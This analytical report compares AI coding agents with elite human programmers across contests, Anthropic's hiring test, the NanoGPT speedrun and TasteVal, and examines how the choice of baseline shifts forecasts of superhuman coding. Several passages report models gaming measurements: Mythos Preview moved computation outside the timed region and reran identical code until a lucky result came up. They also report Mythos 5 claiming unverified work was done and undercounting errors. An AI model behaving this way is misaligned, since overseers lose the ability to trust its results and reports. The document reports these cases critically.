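Programming contests already gather the kind of people an elite baseline needs, largely at someone else's expense. Entrants reach a major final through public results, so a tester doesn't have to rely on CVs or nominations. They try hard because winning brings prestige. Everyone gets the same new problems, time limit and automatic judge. Organisers have usually banned AI help, so contests are one of the few places where top programmers still work unaided.

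The prizes are modest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, one half of an annual final in Japan, offered a total of 1.4 million yen to the top three, plus 600,000 yen to anyone who beat OpenAI's agent and finished first, or about $13,000 in all at 150 yen to the dollar. Hiring a dozen engineers for two eight-hour days at $250 an hour would cost $48,000, and the best in the world might not agree to take part.

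AtCoder's rules also limit the advantage an agent gets from repeated attempts. An agent can write thousands of programs in private, but it must wait five minutes between submissions, like every other entrant. The final ranking depends on each entrant's last submission, which AtCoder tests on new inputs, so a developer can't pick its agent's best attempt after seeing the final scores.

### From student contests to a world final

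At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, only five of the 330 human participants finished ahead of OpenAI's system. A year earlier, OpenAI had placed in the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The main results against older or stronger programmers are:

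| Contest | Human field | Time | Best human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 11 or 12 finalists | 10 hours | 1.81 trillion points (first) | OpenAI: 1.65 trillion (second) |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 139 university teams | 5 hours | 11 of 12 problems | OpenAI: 12 of 12; Google: 10 of 12 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 804 entrants | 4 hours | Second place | Sakana AI: first place |
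| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Top-ranked finalists | 2 days | Well behind the AI | OpenAI: first place |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 12 finalists | 7 hours | 4,300 points | OpenAI: 8,300 points, all 5 problems |

The ICPC (International Collegiate Programming Contest) draws students from about 3,000 universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). St. Petersburg State University had the best human score in 2025, AINews (2025) reports. OpenAI beat that score with two models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* reports that GPT-5 solved 11 problems at the first attempt and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. An official ICPC judge evaluated OpenAI's programs alongside the students', according to The Decoder's *OpenAI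 outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The score is therefore independently verified, but the description of how OpenAI's system worked during the five hours relies on the company's word.

ICPC teams are made up of very good students, but AtCoder's finalists are among the best contest programmers in the world. In a heuristic contest, they compete for the highest score on a problem with no known perfect answer, such as planning a robot's path.

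Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won the 2025 heuristic final and was the only finalist to beat OpenAI's model. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) mentions that he had once worked for OpenAI. His lead over the model was 5.5% in the provisional results and 9.5% in the official ones, according to ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025), and the exact scores in GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* also give 9.5%. The model ran without human help for the full ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants, as The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports. OpenAI sponsored the contest and did not say which model it used.

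ALE-Agent, an AI system entered by the Japanese company Sakana AI, won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests that December. It runs models from OpenAI and Google in parallel and learns from their attempts. The contest problem's author had expected it to be hard for language models. He was surprised when the agent, after trying a huge number of variations, found a method he hadn't anticipated.

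Judged by its December win alone, ALE-Agent would seem much more skilled than it is, just as a single win overstates a person's skill. It came 21st in a similar contest in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, and its record across all its contests, including the win, would rank it only 66th among active human entrants.

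OpenAI's results in 2026 are harder to attribute to luck, because its system won both AtCoder finals in the same week. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem they expected to favour humans, but Psyho said that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors", according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm final, where answers are either right or wrong, the system solved two problems that none of the 12 humans could. A year earlier, OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to enter that division. AtCoder's organisers confirmed both results by giving OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. OpenAI was again a sponsor, but automatic judging leaves a sponsor little room to influence the scores.

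### Better, but how much faster or cheaper?

ALE-Agent did better than the humans, but it cost about $1,300 to run for four hours, while an engineer at $250 an hour would have cost $1,000. It called its models 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute.

No such figure is available for OpenAI's entries. An OpenAI researcher told viewers of the 2026 algorithm final that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computing during the contest. It had no internet access. The Decoder doesn't report a cost, so it is unclear whether the system would meet a cost-parity rule like Lifland and Jurkovic's.

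The AI's speed advantage is also unclear. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score in the 2026 heuristic final, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If they needed three more days, they would take five days to do what the AI did in two, which would make the AI 2.5 times as fast. But the AI may have passed the best human's final score within a few hours. If so, its speed advantage in reaching that score would be much larger. A record of each entrant's score over time would show the size of this advantage.

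The algorithm final has a similar limitation. OpenAI's system apparently solved the first three problems within an hour, including one that no human solved in seven hours. But the humans had to divide their time among five problems, and someone who spent all seven hours on that problem might have solved it, so the result doesn't show that the system was at least seven times as fast.

### Anthropic's hiring test

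A company can also collect results from skilled people by testing its job applicants. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that Hume wrote for Anthropic's performance engineering team, which makes programs run fast on AI chips. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 applicants have rewritten a slow program to finish in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. They had four hours at first and later two. Unlike most contests, the test allows AI help, because the engineers use AI on the job.

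By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume wrote a harder version that began where Opus 4 had started to struggle. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result at two hours.

That human had relied heavily on Claude 4, so this was an aided baseline. Claude also had help. It had stopped partway through after concluding that the chip's memory made further progress impossible, and it found a way around this limit only after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable. Anthropic later ran the model in its own testing system, which gives it more computing power, and Hume says these runs confirmed it could beat people in two hours.

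| Attempt | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, informal session | 1,790 (about equal to the best human at two hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in the testing system | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the testing system | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved system | 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 3 hours | 1,378 |
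| Claude Fable 5, 4 hours | 999 |
| Best human, unlimited time | Not published |

With unlimited time, people were still ahead when Hume wrote in early 2026. Anthropic released the test as an open challenge. In notes quoted in Yi's *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, the company described the best human result as "substantially better" than any of Claude's but refused to say by how much.

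The more recent figures, for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, come from a public leaderboard that, like the NanoGPT speedrun, turns an optimisation task into an ongoing contest. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* warns that each figure comes from a single run that others may not be able to reproduce. Fable 5 needed 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5 did at its best. It may or may not have beaten the human record, which Anthropic could settle by publishing the record's cycle count.

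The best score among 1,000 applicants is a high bar for a two-hour test, but it may not be an elite one. Hume says that people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so the time limit favours an AI that reads quickly. The best applicant may also be weaker than the best engineer already at the company. When Hume wrote a replacement test, one of his colleagues scored higher than any candidate had so far.

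The replacement also shows that whether engineers beat a model can depend on how familiar the problem is to it. Hume first tried a puzzle based on one of his trickier jobs at Anthropic, rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 solved it once he gave it more time to think. He believes it could draw on what many other engineers had written about similar problems, whereas he had worked out his own solution from first principles. He then wrote puzzles for an imaginary chip with a tiny and very restrictive set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed on the first of these, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people new to the puzzles could still outperform it.

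### The 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Between those releases, Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times and Opus 4.6 reached 34 times, according to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concludes that Claude took less than a year to become "superhuman" at this kind of work, in which someone else has set the goal and the measure of success.

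The article describes the human only as "a skilled human researcher", while Anthropic's system cards refer to "top human performance thresholds" (Mythos Preview) and the "highest human baselines" (the June card for Claude Mythos 5). But the thresholds are the hours of human work that a score is equivalent to, so "top" may only mean the largest number of hours. The figure of four to eight hours could be one engineer's measured time, the range for several people, or an estimate. Readers can't tell whether the person was Anthropic's best engineer at this work or a competent colleague who had never seen the code. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report this kind of detail.

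The gap between Mythos Preview's speed-up of 52 times and a person's 4 times also doesn't show that the model is 13 times as good. Anthropic warns against anchoring on the multiple, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Human gains can also arrive unevenly. In its thresholds for another task, speeding up a small program for AI chips, Anthropic equates one hour of human work with a speed-up of 4 times, eight hours with 200 times, and 40 hours with 300 times. If people made similar progress on the training code, someone who took four hours to reach 4 times might get much further by the end of the week.

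A better engineer would probably narrow the gap. If the company's best engineer were four times as fast as the person behind Anthropic's figure, they would reach a fourfold improvement in one to two hours. The best of 100 programmers would typically have about that lead over the median if speeds varied as much as they did among Nichols's programmers. Nobody knows how much improvement such an engineer would reach in eight hours, and a model would have to beat that result to be called superhuman.

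Anthropic also excluded runs with problems such as cheating from its average. In some runs of the training task, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. An entrant caught doing this in a contest would be disqualified. Excluding these runs is a sensible way to measure how well the model performs without cheating, but the average would have been lower if they had counted as failures.

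### From contest wins to engineering work

Programmers in a contest are told exactly what to maximise, while engineers at work often have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the result. When a user asked Mythos Preview to speed up some code, the model finished its improvements and then ran about 160 more experiments, many of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one such fluke as a new best. These repeated runs would not have improved its score in a contest that counts simulated clock cycles, so the contest would not have revealed this flaw.

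Anthropic found similar problems in a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41, the model stated a guess as fact without checking, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case it told an engineer that a newly released change was healthy after looking for only one type of error. After the engineer learned that something was wrong, the model undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

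Anthropic says that recent models have passed its highest human baselines on many of its automated research tasks, but judges that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. That judgement is qualitative, and the company has an interest in the answer. The examples of failure make the judgement believable, though Anthropic chose them and does not report how often its own engineers make similar mistakes.

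Contests are also short, and entrants start from nothing or from a small program. The longest in the table lasted two days, while a superhuman coder must also handle projects that take an engineer months, inside code that other people wrote. According to Hume, Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do, but they now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. The tests therefore leave out much of the work that Anthropic still needs engineers to do.

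Contest results are still valuable because they measure the top of the human range. A sceptic can dismiss a win over METR's contractors because better engineers exist, but can hardly make that objection to a win over AtCoder's finalists. Agents lost in 2025 but won in 2026, which shows that they can devise difficult algorithms. Their failures at work must therefore have other causes, such as missing context and poor checking.

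Some engineering work also closely resembles a contest. AtCoder's heuristic problems are modelled on industrial problems such as delivery routing and factory scheduling, and speeding up AI training code is valuable work that a computer can score. On jobs like these, beating the best contest programmers is fairly direct evidence of superhuman quality.

Hume's test predicted how well people would do in the job. One early applicant scored far above everyone else, and soon after Anthropic hired him he found a way round a software fault that was blocking a launch. A high score is evidence about a person's other work partly because people who can optimise a difficult program can usually tell whether their own measurements are sound. But Mythos Preview's search for lucky measurements suggests that these abilities don't go together as reliably in an AI, so the same score is weaker evidence about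 the rest of its work.

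## Who does better when experts and agents are given the same budget?

An agent can start writing code within seconds, while an engineer may read for hours before changing anything. The agent often takes an early lead, and the engineer overtakes it only if the test lasts long enough. The winner can therefore depend on how large the budget is and whether the tester measures it in hours, dollars or compute.

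### Early leads for agents

METR reports that agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones in its own RE-Bench in 2024, and that the same thing happened a year later in *PaperBench*, an OpenAI study. In it, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of AI research papers, writing all the code from scratch. They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three human attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

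OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours. It led at first but hardly improved after the first hour. The people overtook it after about 24 hours, so a six-hour test would have shown the agent ahead. On three of the papers, the best human attempts earned 41.4% of the marks after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

An hour of o1 cost less than an hour of an engineer's time. Starace and colleagues put the cost of a 12-hour o1 run at about $400, so 36 hours would cost about $1,200, while 48 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would cost $4,800. But o1 had stopped improving, so spending the other $3,600 on a longer run would probably have helped little. The participants could also use ChatGPT and other assistants, so their results are a baseline for people working with AI help.

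### Why an agent might stop improving

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving a program to picking apples. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low branches. A person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree. In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is:

λ × e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*hH*)

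Here λ is the share of improvements the agent can find, *H* and *A* are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and *h* and *a* describe how quickly each finds improvements for a given amount spent. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds those at ten times an engineer's rate per dollar (*a* is 1 and *h* is 0.1 per $1,000).

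| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by the engineer alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The engineer overtakes the agent just above $5,000. The table also shows that although the agent beats the engineer at $1,000, spending another $1,000 on it doesn't bring the same gain. The agent finds only another 9% of the improvements, because it has already found most of those it can.

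An agent that does worse than an engineer at a large budget can still be worth using. In this example, the best way to spend $10,000 is to put about $1,800 toward the agent and the rest toward the engineer. This finds 71% of the improvements, compared with 63% for the engineer alone.

The result also depends on who worked on the program before the test. If a similar agent had already spent $2,000 on it, the engineer would lead from the first dollar. Earlier work by people has no such effect in the model, which assumes that they make easy and hard improvements at the same rate and so leave the mix unchanged. Real engineers presumably make many of the easy improvements first, so a program that people have optimised for years may also have few improvements left that an agent could find.

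Cunningham and Shetty cite several cases in which agents found many small improvements but no deep ones. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the training time by around 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two improvements from AI systems gained about 1% each, while a new training method devised by people had gained 21%. That comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because the human method dates from the contest's first months, and no contribution since early 2025 has gained more than 8%.

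The model can't predict how far an agent will get, because an improvement counts as a low apple only if the agent can find it, so a tester has to run the agent until it stalls. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of what agents could add in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

### Where the cost curves cross

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's ability by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement from the same starting point. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and people achieve more with a larger one. Finding the horizon requires plotting improvement against spending for both people and the agent to see where the curves cross.

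METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants use the same eight GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and compete to train a language model to predict unseen text to a fixed standard in the least time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

This public history can serve as an elite baseline that no tester had to commission. Ten contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up. They chose the problem themselves and worked on it for as long as they liked, but no one timed them, so METR had to estimate how much work their records took.

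METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the work involved, which came to about 10 hours for each 1%. The model's estimates were too low on the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

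The interviews and the judge agree less than they seem to, because METR used one to correct the other. Its margin of error for the correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so a 1% gain could cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. More reassuringly, the estimated cost stayed roughly the same as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which is why METR can draw the human curve as a straight line.

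The true cost is probably higher. One contributor spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would add 28 to each, more than the average of 24 that contributors reported for the six records. The estimate also omits people who tried and failed to set a record. The rate of $150 an hour is roughly a junior AI researcher's salary, and speedrun record holders could probably earn more.

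### The gains that were only noise

METR then ran six agents, each on a different model, starting from the 78th record, which dates from March 2026 and takes about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 GPUs for its experiments.

Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an apparent gain may be luck. METR therefore reran each apparently improved version at least 40 times. All the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300.

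By the end, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimate of human costs, people could have achieved the same speedups for $3,750 and $2,500, respectively.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only some of these gains, worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected tricks that fitted the target too closely, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the required standard. The maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way to load data, the "coolest one", but described most as "fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help anyone training a different model.

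The agents also spent wastefully on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. By contrast, one contributor had spent only about $3,000 on computing across 18 records. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," a contributor told METR. METR expects a better setup to make the agents cheaper without changing their horizons much, because their progress had already flattened.

Changing the assumed cost of human work has a much larger effect.

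| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

An engineer paid $150 an hour would reach the $1,000 figure by working about two and a half times as fast as METR estimates, which is roughly how much faster the best of ten programmers might be than the median. Comparing Opus 4.8 with that engineer would cut its horizon from $3,300 to $120. If the engineer also charged two and a half times as much, the horizon would stay at $3,300. The horizon measures value for money, so a tester who wants to know whether an agent is more skilled than the best engineer also needs to publish the hours. METR suggests reporting a time equivalent alongside the dollar figure.

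METR lists other reasons for caution. The speedrun is a single problem, and its language model is tiny by the standards of AI companies. Agents had already contributed to the code before the 78th record, which probably shortened the horizons. AI companies haven't said whether they train their models on the speedrun. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, METR found Claude Opus 4.7 applying later improvements it remembered from training, and did not use those results. The models in the main runs showed no knowledge of records after the 78th.

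The results also go out of date quickly. In its report on the new measure, The Decoder pointed out that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, all of which were already released.

### TasteVal's experts and their budget

Newer models did much better in TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. Its eight AI research tasks are secret, but they released one that they had decided not to use, which gives an idea of the rest. The goal of that task is to pick 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible. The languages count equally, but the pool has over 100 times as much Mandarin as Zulu.

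TasteVal tests how well an expert or model designs experiments and interprets the results, not how well they code. The expert or model acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so an engineer who writes better code than Opus 4.8 gains no advantage from that skill. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

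Each attempt gets 40 hours of work from a single GPU, to be used within 120 hours of real time. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can stop to think without using them up.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. They paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and told them only roughly what the problem would be. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The human baseline for each task was the best expert attempt, while each model's score was an average over six runs. This favours the experts, although the best of two or three people is usually not far above a typical member of the group.

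The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute the expert baseline uses to reach a given score divided by the compute a model uses to reach the same score. If the best expert finishes with a score of 70 after 40 GPU-hours and a model reaches 70 after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If a weaker model finishes with a score of 50 after using all 40 hours, and the expert had passed 50 after 10, its multiplier is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25.

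This calculation gives a model no credit for any improvement beyond the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0. They convert the results into expert units using other models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the expert, so the multipliers at the top of their ranking are indirect estimates.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
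|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24 to 1.11) | 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

A multiplier of 2.30 means reaching the expert's score in about 17 GPU-hours instead of 40. The difference in final results is smaller, with Opus 5.5 improving on the weak starting solution by 14% more than the best expert did.

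Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by resampling the tasks and the models' runs but kept the experts' results fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty in those results. If the experts had needed 13% less computing, the bottom of the interval would have fallen to 1.

TasteVal also shows how experiments can limit an agent's speed. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours. Even if Opus 5.5 thought instantly and the Coder wrote code instantly, the experiments would still take about 17 hours, making the agent about four times as fast as the experts. A superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer, which no agent could achieve on work like this without far fewer or shorter experiments.

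### No late comeback by the experts

An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, with the expert's time priced at $119 an hour. One expert attempt therefore cost about as much as 32 runs of the model. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. The two curves never cross within the budgets they tested, so the model has no well-defined expenditure horizon on those tasks.

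Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the results as if everyone had stopped earlier. With any budget from 10 to 40 GPU-hours, Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4. People had pulled ahead by the end of PaperBench, but the experts here weren't catching up. Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear evidence that more GPU time would have changed that.

How much a model thinks between experiments can determine whether it beats the experts. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. In another version, Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose to 2.11, with an interval of 1.47 to 2.96, and each run cost 53% more than at the ordinary maximum setting. The model went from clearly worse than the experts at the cheapest setting to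 clearly better at the most expensive one, which still cost a small fraction of an expert's attempt.

### Why the two studies disagree

An agent soon falls behind people on the NanoGPT speedrun but beats them throughout TasteVal. The studies differ in several ways.

| | NanoGPT speedrun | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write code to train one model faster | Design experiments for eight problems while another agent codes |
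| Starting point | Code that people had improved for almost two years | A deliberately weak solution |
| People | Contributors who knew the code well | Specialists new to the task |
| Measure | Improvement for the money | Computing needed to reach the same score |
| Strongest models | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |

Newer models are only part of the explanation, because both studies tested Opus 4.8. In TasteVal it roughly matched the best experts' final scores at a small fraction of their cost, but on the speedrun it fell behind after $3,300 of spending.

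The starting point probably matters more. Known methods can improve a weak solution a lot, and they were enough to do well in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 model-submitted solutions and found none with a genuinely new component. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. By the 78th speedrun record, contributors had used up many of the known methods. According to METR's AI judge, an original idea takes about eight times as much work for each 1% gain as a borrowed one. An agent that is good at combining known methods should therefore do well in TasteVal but soon get stuck on the speedrun.

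The people also differed greatly in how well they knew the code. One speedrun contributor needed about 70 hours to set a first record, mostly to learn the code and how to submit an entry. The same contributor's last record took 10 minutes, a time the contributor called unrepresentative. TasteVal's experts had about 67 hours in all. They resemble METR's contractors, who worked on unfamiliar code, while the speedrun contributors are closer to METR's maintainers.

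Some of the experts' difficulties came from the format. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per attempt by the experts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' experiments were usually rejected because the description was too vague. The rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, but they must have taken up some of the experts' working hours.

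Noise may also have hurt the agents more on the speedrun. In the TasteVal attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Skipping repeats is a small handicap in TasteVal, where the scoring has little noise by design, but a serious one on a problem where most remaining gains are below 1%.

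The different measures do not explain the disagreement, because using the same measure in both studies would have pushed the results further apart. If Jaffe and Sherburn had counted dollars, Opus 5.5's lead would have been much larger, because its runs cost so little. If METR had counted GPU-hours, its agents would probably have looked even worse, since they could use 32 GPUs while contributors did most of their experiments on one.

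Neither study covers everything researchers do. TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem and a clear way to score solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts might also have done worse on this harder version, which they never tried. Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill, and models still seem weaker at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

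TasteVal can't show whether Opus 5.5 would beat the same experts if they wrote their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its multiplier hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84), but they ran no such test with people. They could repeat the study with engineers who code for themselves and have several weeks to learn the codebase first. TasteVal's 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000. Adding two weeks of paid preparation for each engineer, at 40 hours a week and the same $119 an hour, would roughly double that.

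## How far does the choice of baseline move the date of a superhuman claim?

Elite engineers set a higher bar than METR's contractors, so agents reach it later. The delay depends on how much higher the bar is and how fast agents are improving. METR's time horizons have recently doubled every three or four months, so even a bar many times higher may put off a superhuman claim by only a year or so.

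### The delay formula

Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every *D* months. If the best agents reach a bar today, they will reach one twice as high after *D* months and one four times as high after 2*D* months. A bar *F* times as high takes log₂(*F*) doublings, so the delay is:

delay = *D* × log₂(*F*)

METR's maintainers resolved issues in their own code about 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. Measured by the maintainers' times, an agent's horizon would shrink by the same factor, and it would have to double 2.3 to 4.2 times to make up the difference.

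| Doubling time | Source | Delay for a factor of 5 | Delay for a factor of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, January 2026, data since 2024 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate, April 2026 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 207 days | METR's 2025 paper, data since 2019 | 16 months | 28 months |

An error in the doubling time changes the delay proportionally, but an error in *F* changes it less than proportionally. Raising *F* from 5 to 18 makes the bar 3.6 times as high but the delay only 1.8 times as long. The estimated doubling time also depends on which months the forecaster uses. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the long run. If *F* is 18, those figures give delays of about 18, 25 and 29 months.

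The formula assumes steady growth. Lifland and Jurkovic thought there was a 40% to 45% chance that growth would speed up, which they modelled by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, growing by a factor of 18 then takes 14 months instead of 17. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, which they considered much less likely, it takes nearly 20 months. If growth accelerates, all future doublings take no more than 40 months in total, so choosing a stronger human baseline could not delay a claim by more than that.

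The formula also assumes that the better engineers are faster by the same factor on every task. METR's data suggest that this is wrong for maintainers.

### Why a gap in context differs from a gap in skill

In all four of METR's comparisons, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer. The ratios vary so much mainly because three of the jobs took the maintainer 5 minutes and the other took 20. If unfamiliar code adds about 80 minutes to a newcomer's time, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take the newcomer nine hours and 20 minutes, a ratio of only 1.17. At a doubling time of four months, that ratio delays a claim by less than a month. The real ratio is probably higher, because a newcomer has to learn more of the code for a bigger job, but there is little reason to expect a ratio of 18 on a week-long job.

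An AI company can also remove much of the context gap. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 piece from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that a company could train a model on its own codebase. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that adapting a capable agent to a company's exact projects would be quick, with median estimates of 1.7 and 0.4 months respectively.

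A gap in skill is less likely to disappear as tasks get longer, because an ordinary engineer gets time to learn the code but not to become one of the best in the field. If speeds vary as much as they did among Nichols's programmers, the best of 100 is typically 4.4 times as fast as the median, which delays the claim by 6 months at the fastest doubling time in the table and 15 months at the slowest.

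Even 4.4 may be too low, because a ratio of completion times leaves out tasks that ordinary engineers can't complete at all. Redwood Research makes a similar point about METR's horizons, which compare agents with "pretty good" engineers. Only a much better engineer could finish some hard tasks in a reasonable time, so an agent with a long horizon may still fail on them. Redwood also says that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. If horizons double every four months, a year corresponds to a factor of 8.

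Anthropic's hiring test is a counterexample. Claude models went from outdoing more than half of the applicants to matching the best in only nine months, though Anthropic made the test harder during that time.

### The same bar on different measures

TasteVal, the test of experiment design, shows how much the delay depends on what a tester measures. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (uncertainty range 1.7 to 5.0), while the models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8). At these rates, doubling the baseline would delay a superhuman claim by 3.0 months if the tester measures the compute multiplier and by 14.6 months if the tester measures final scores.

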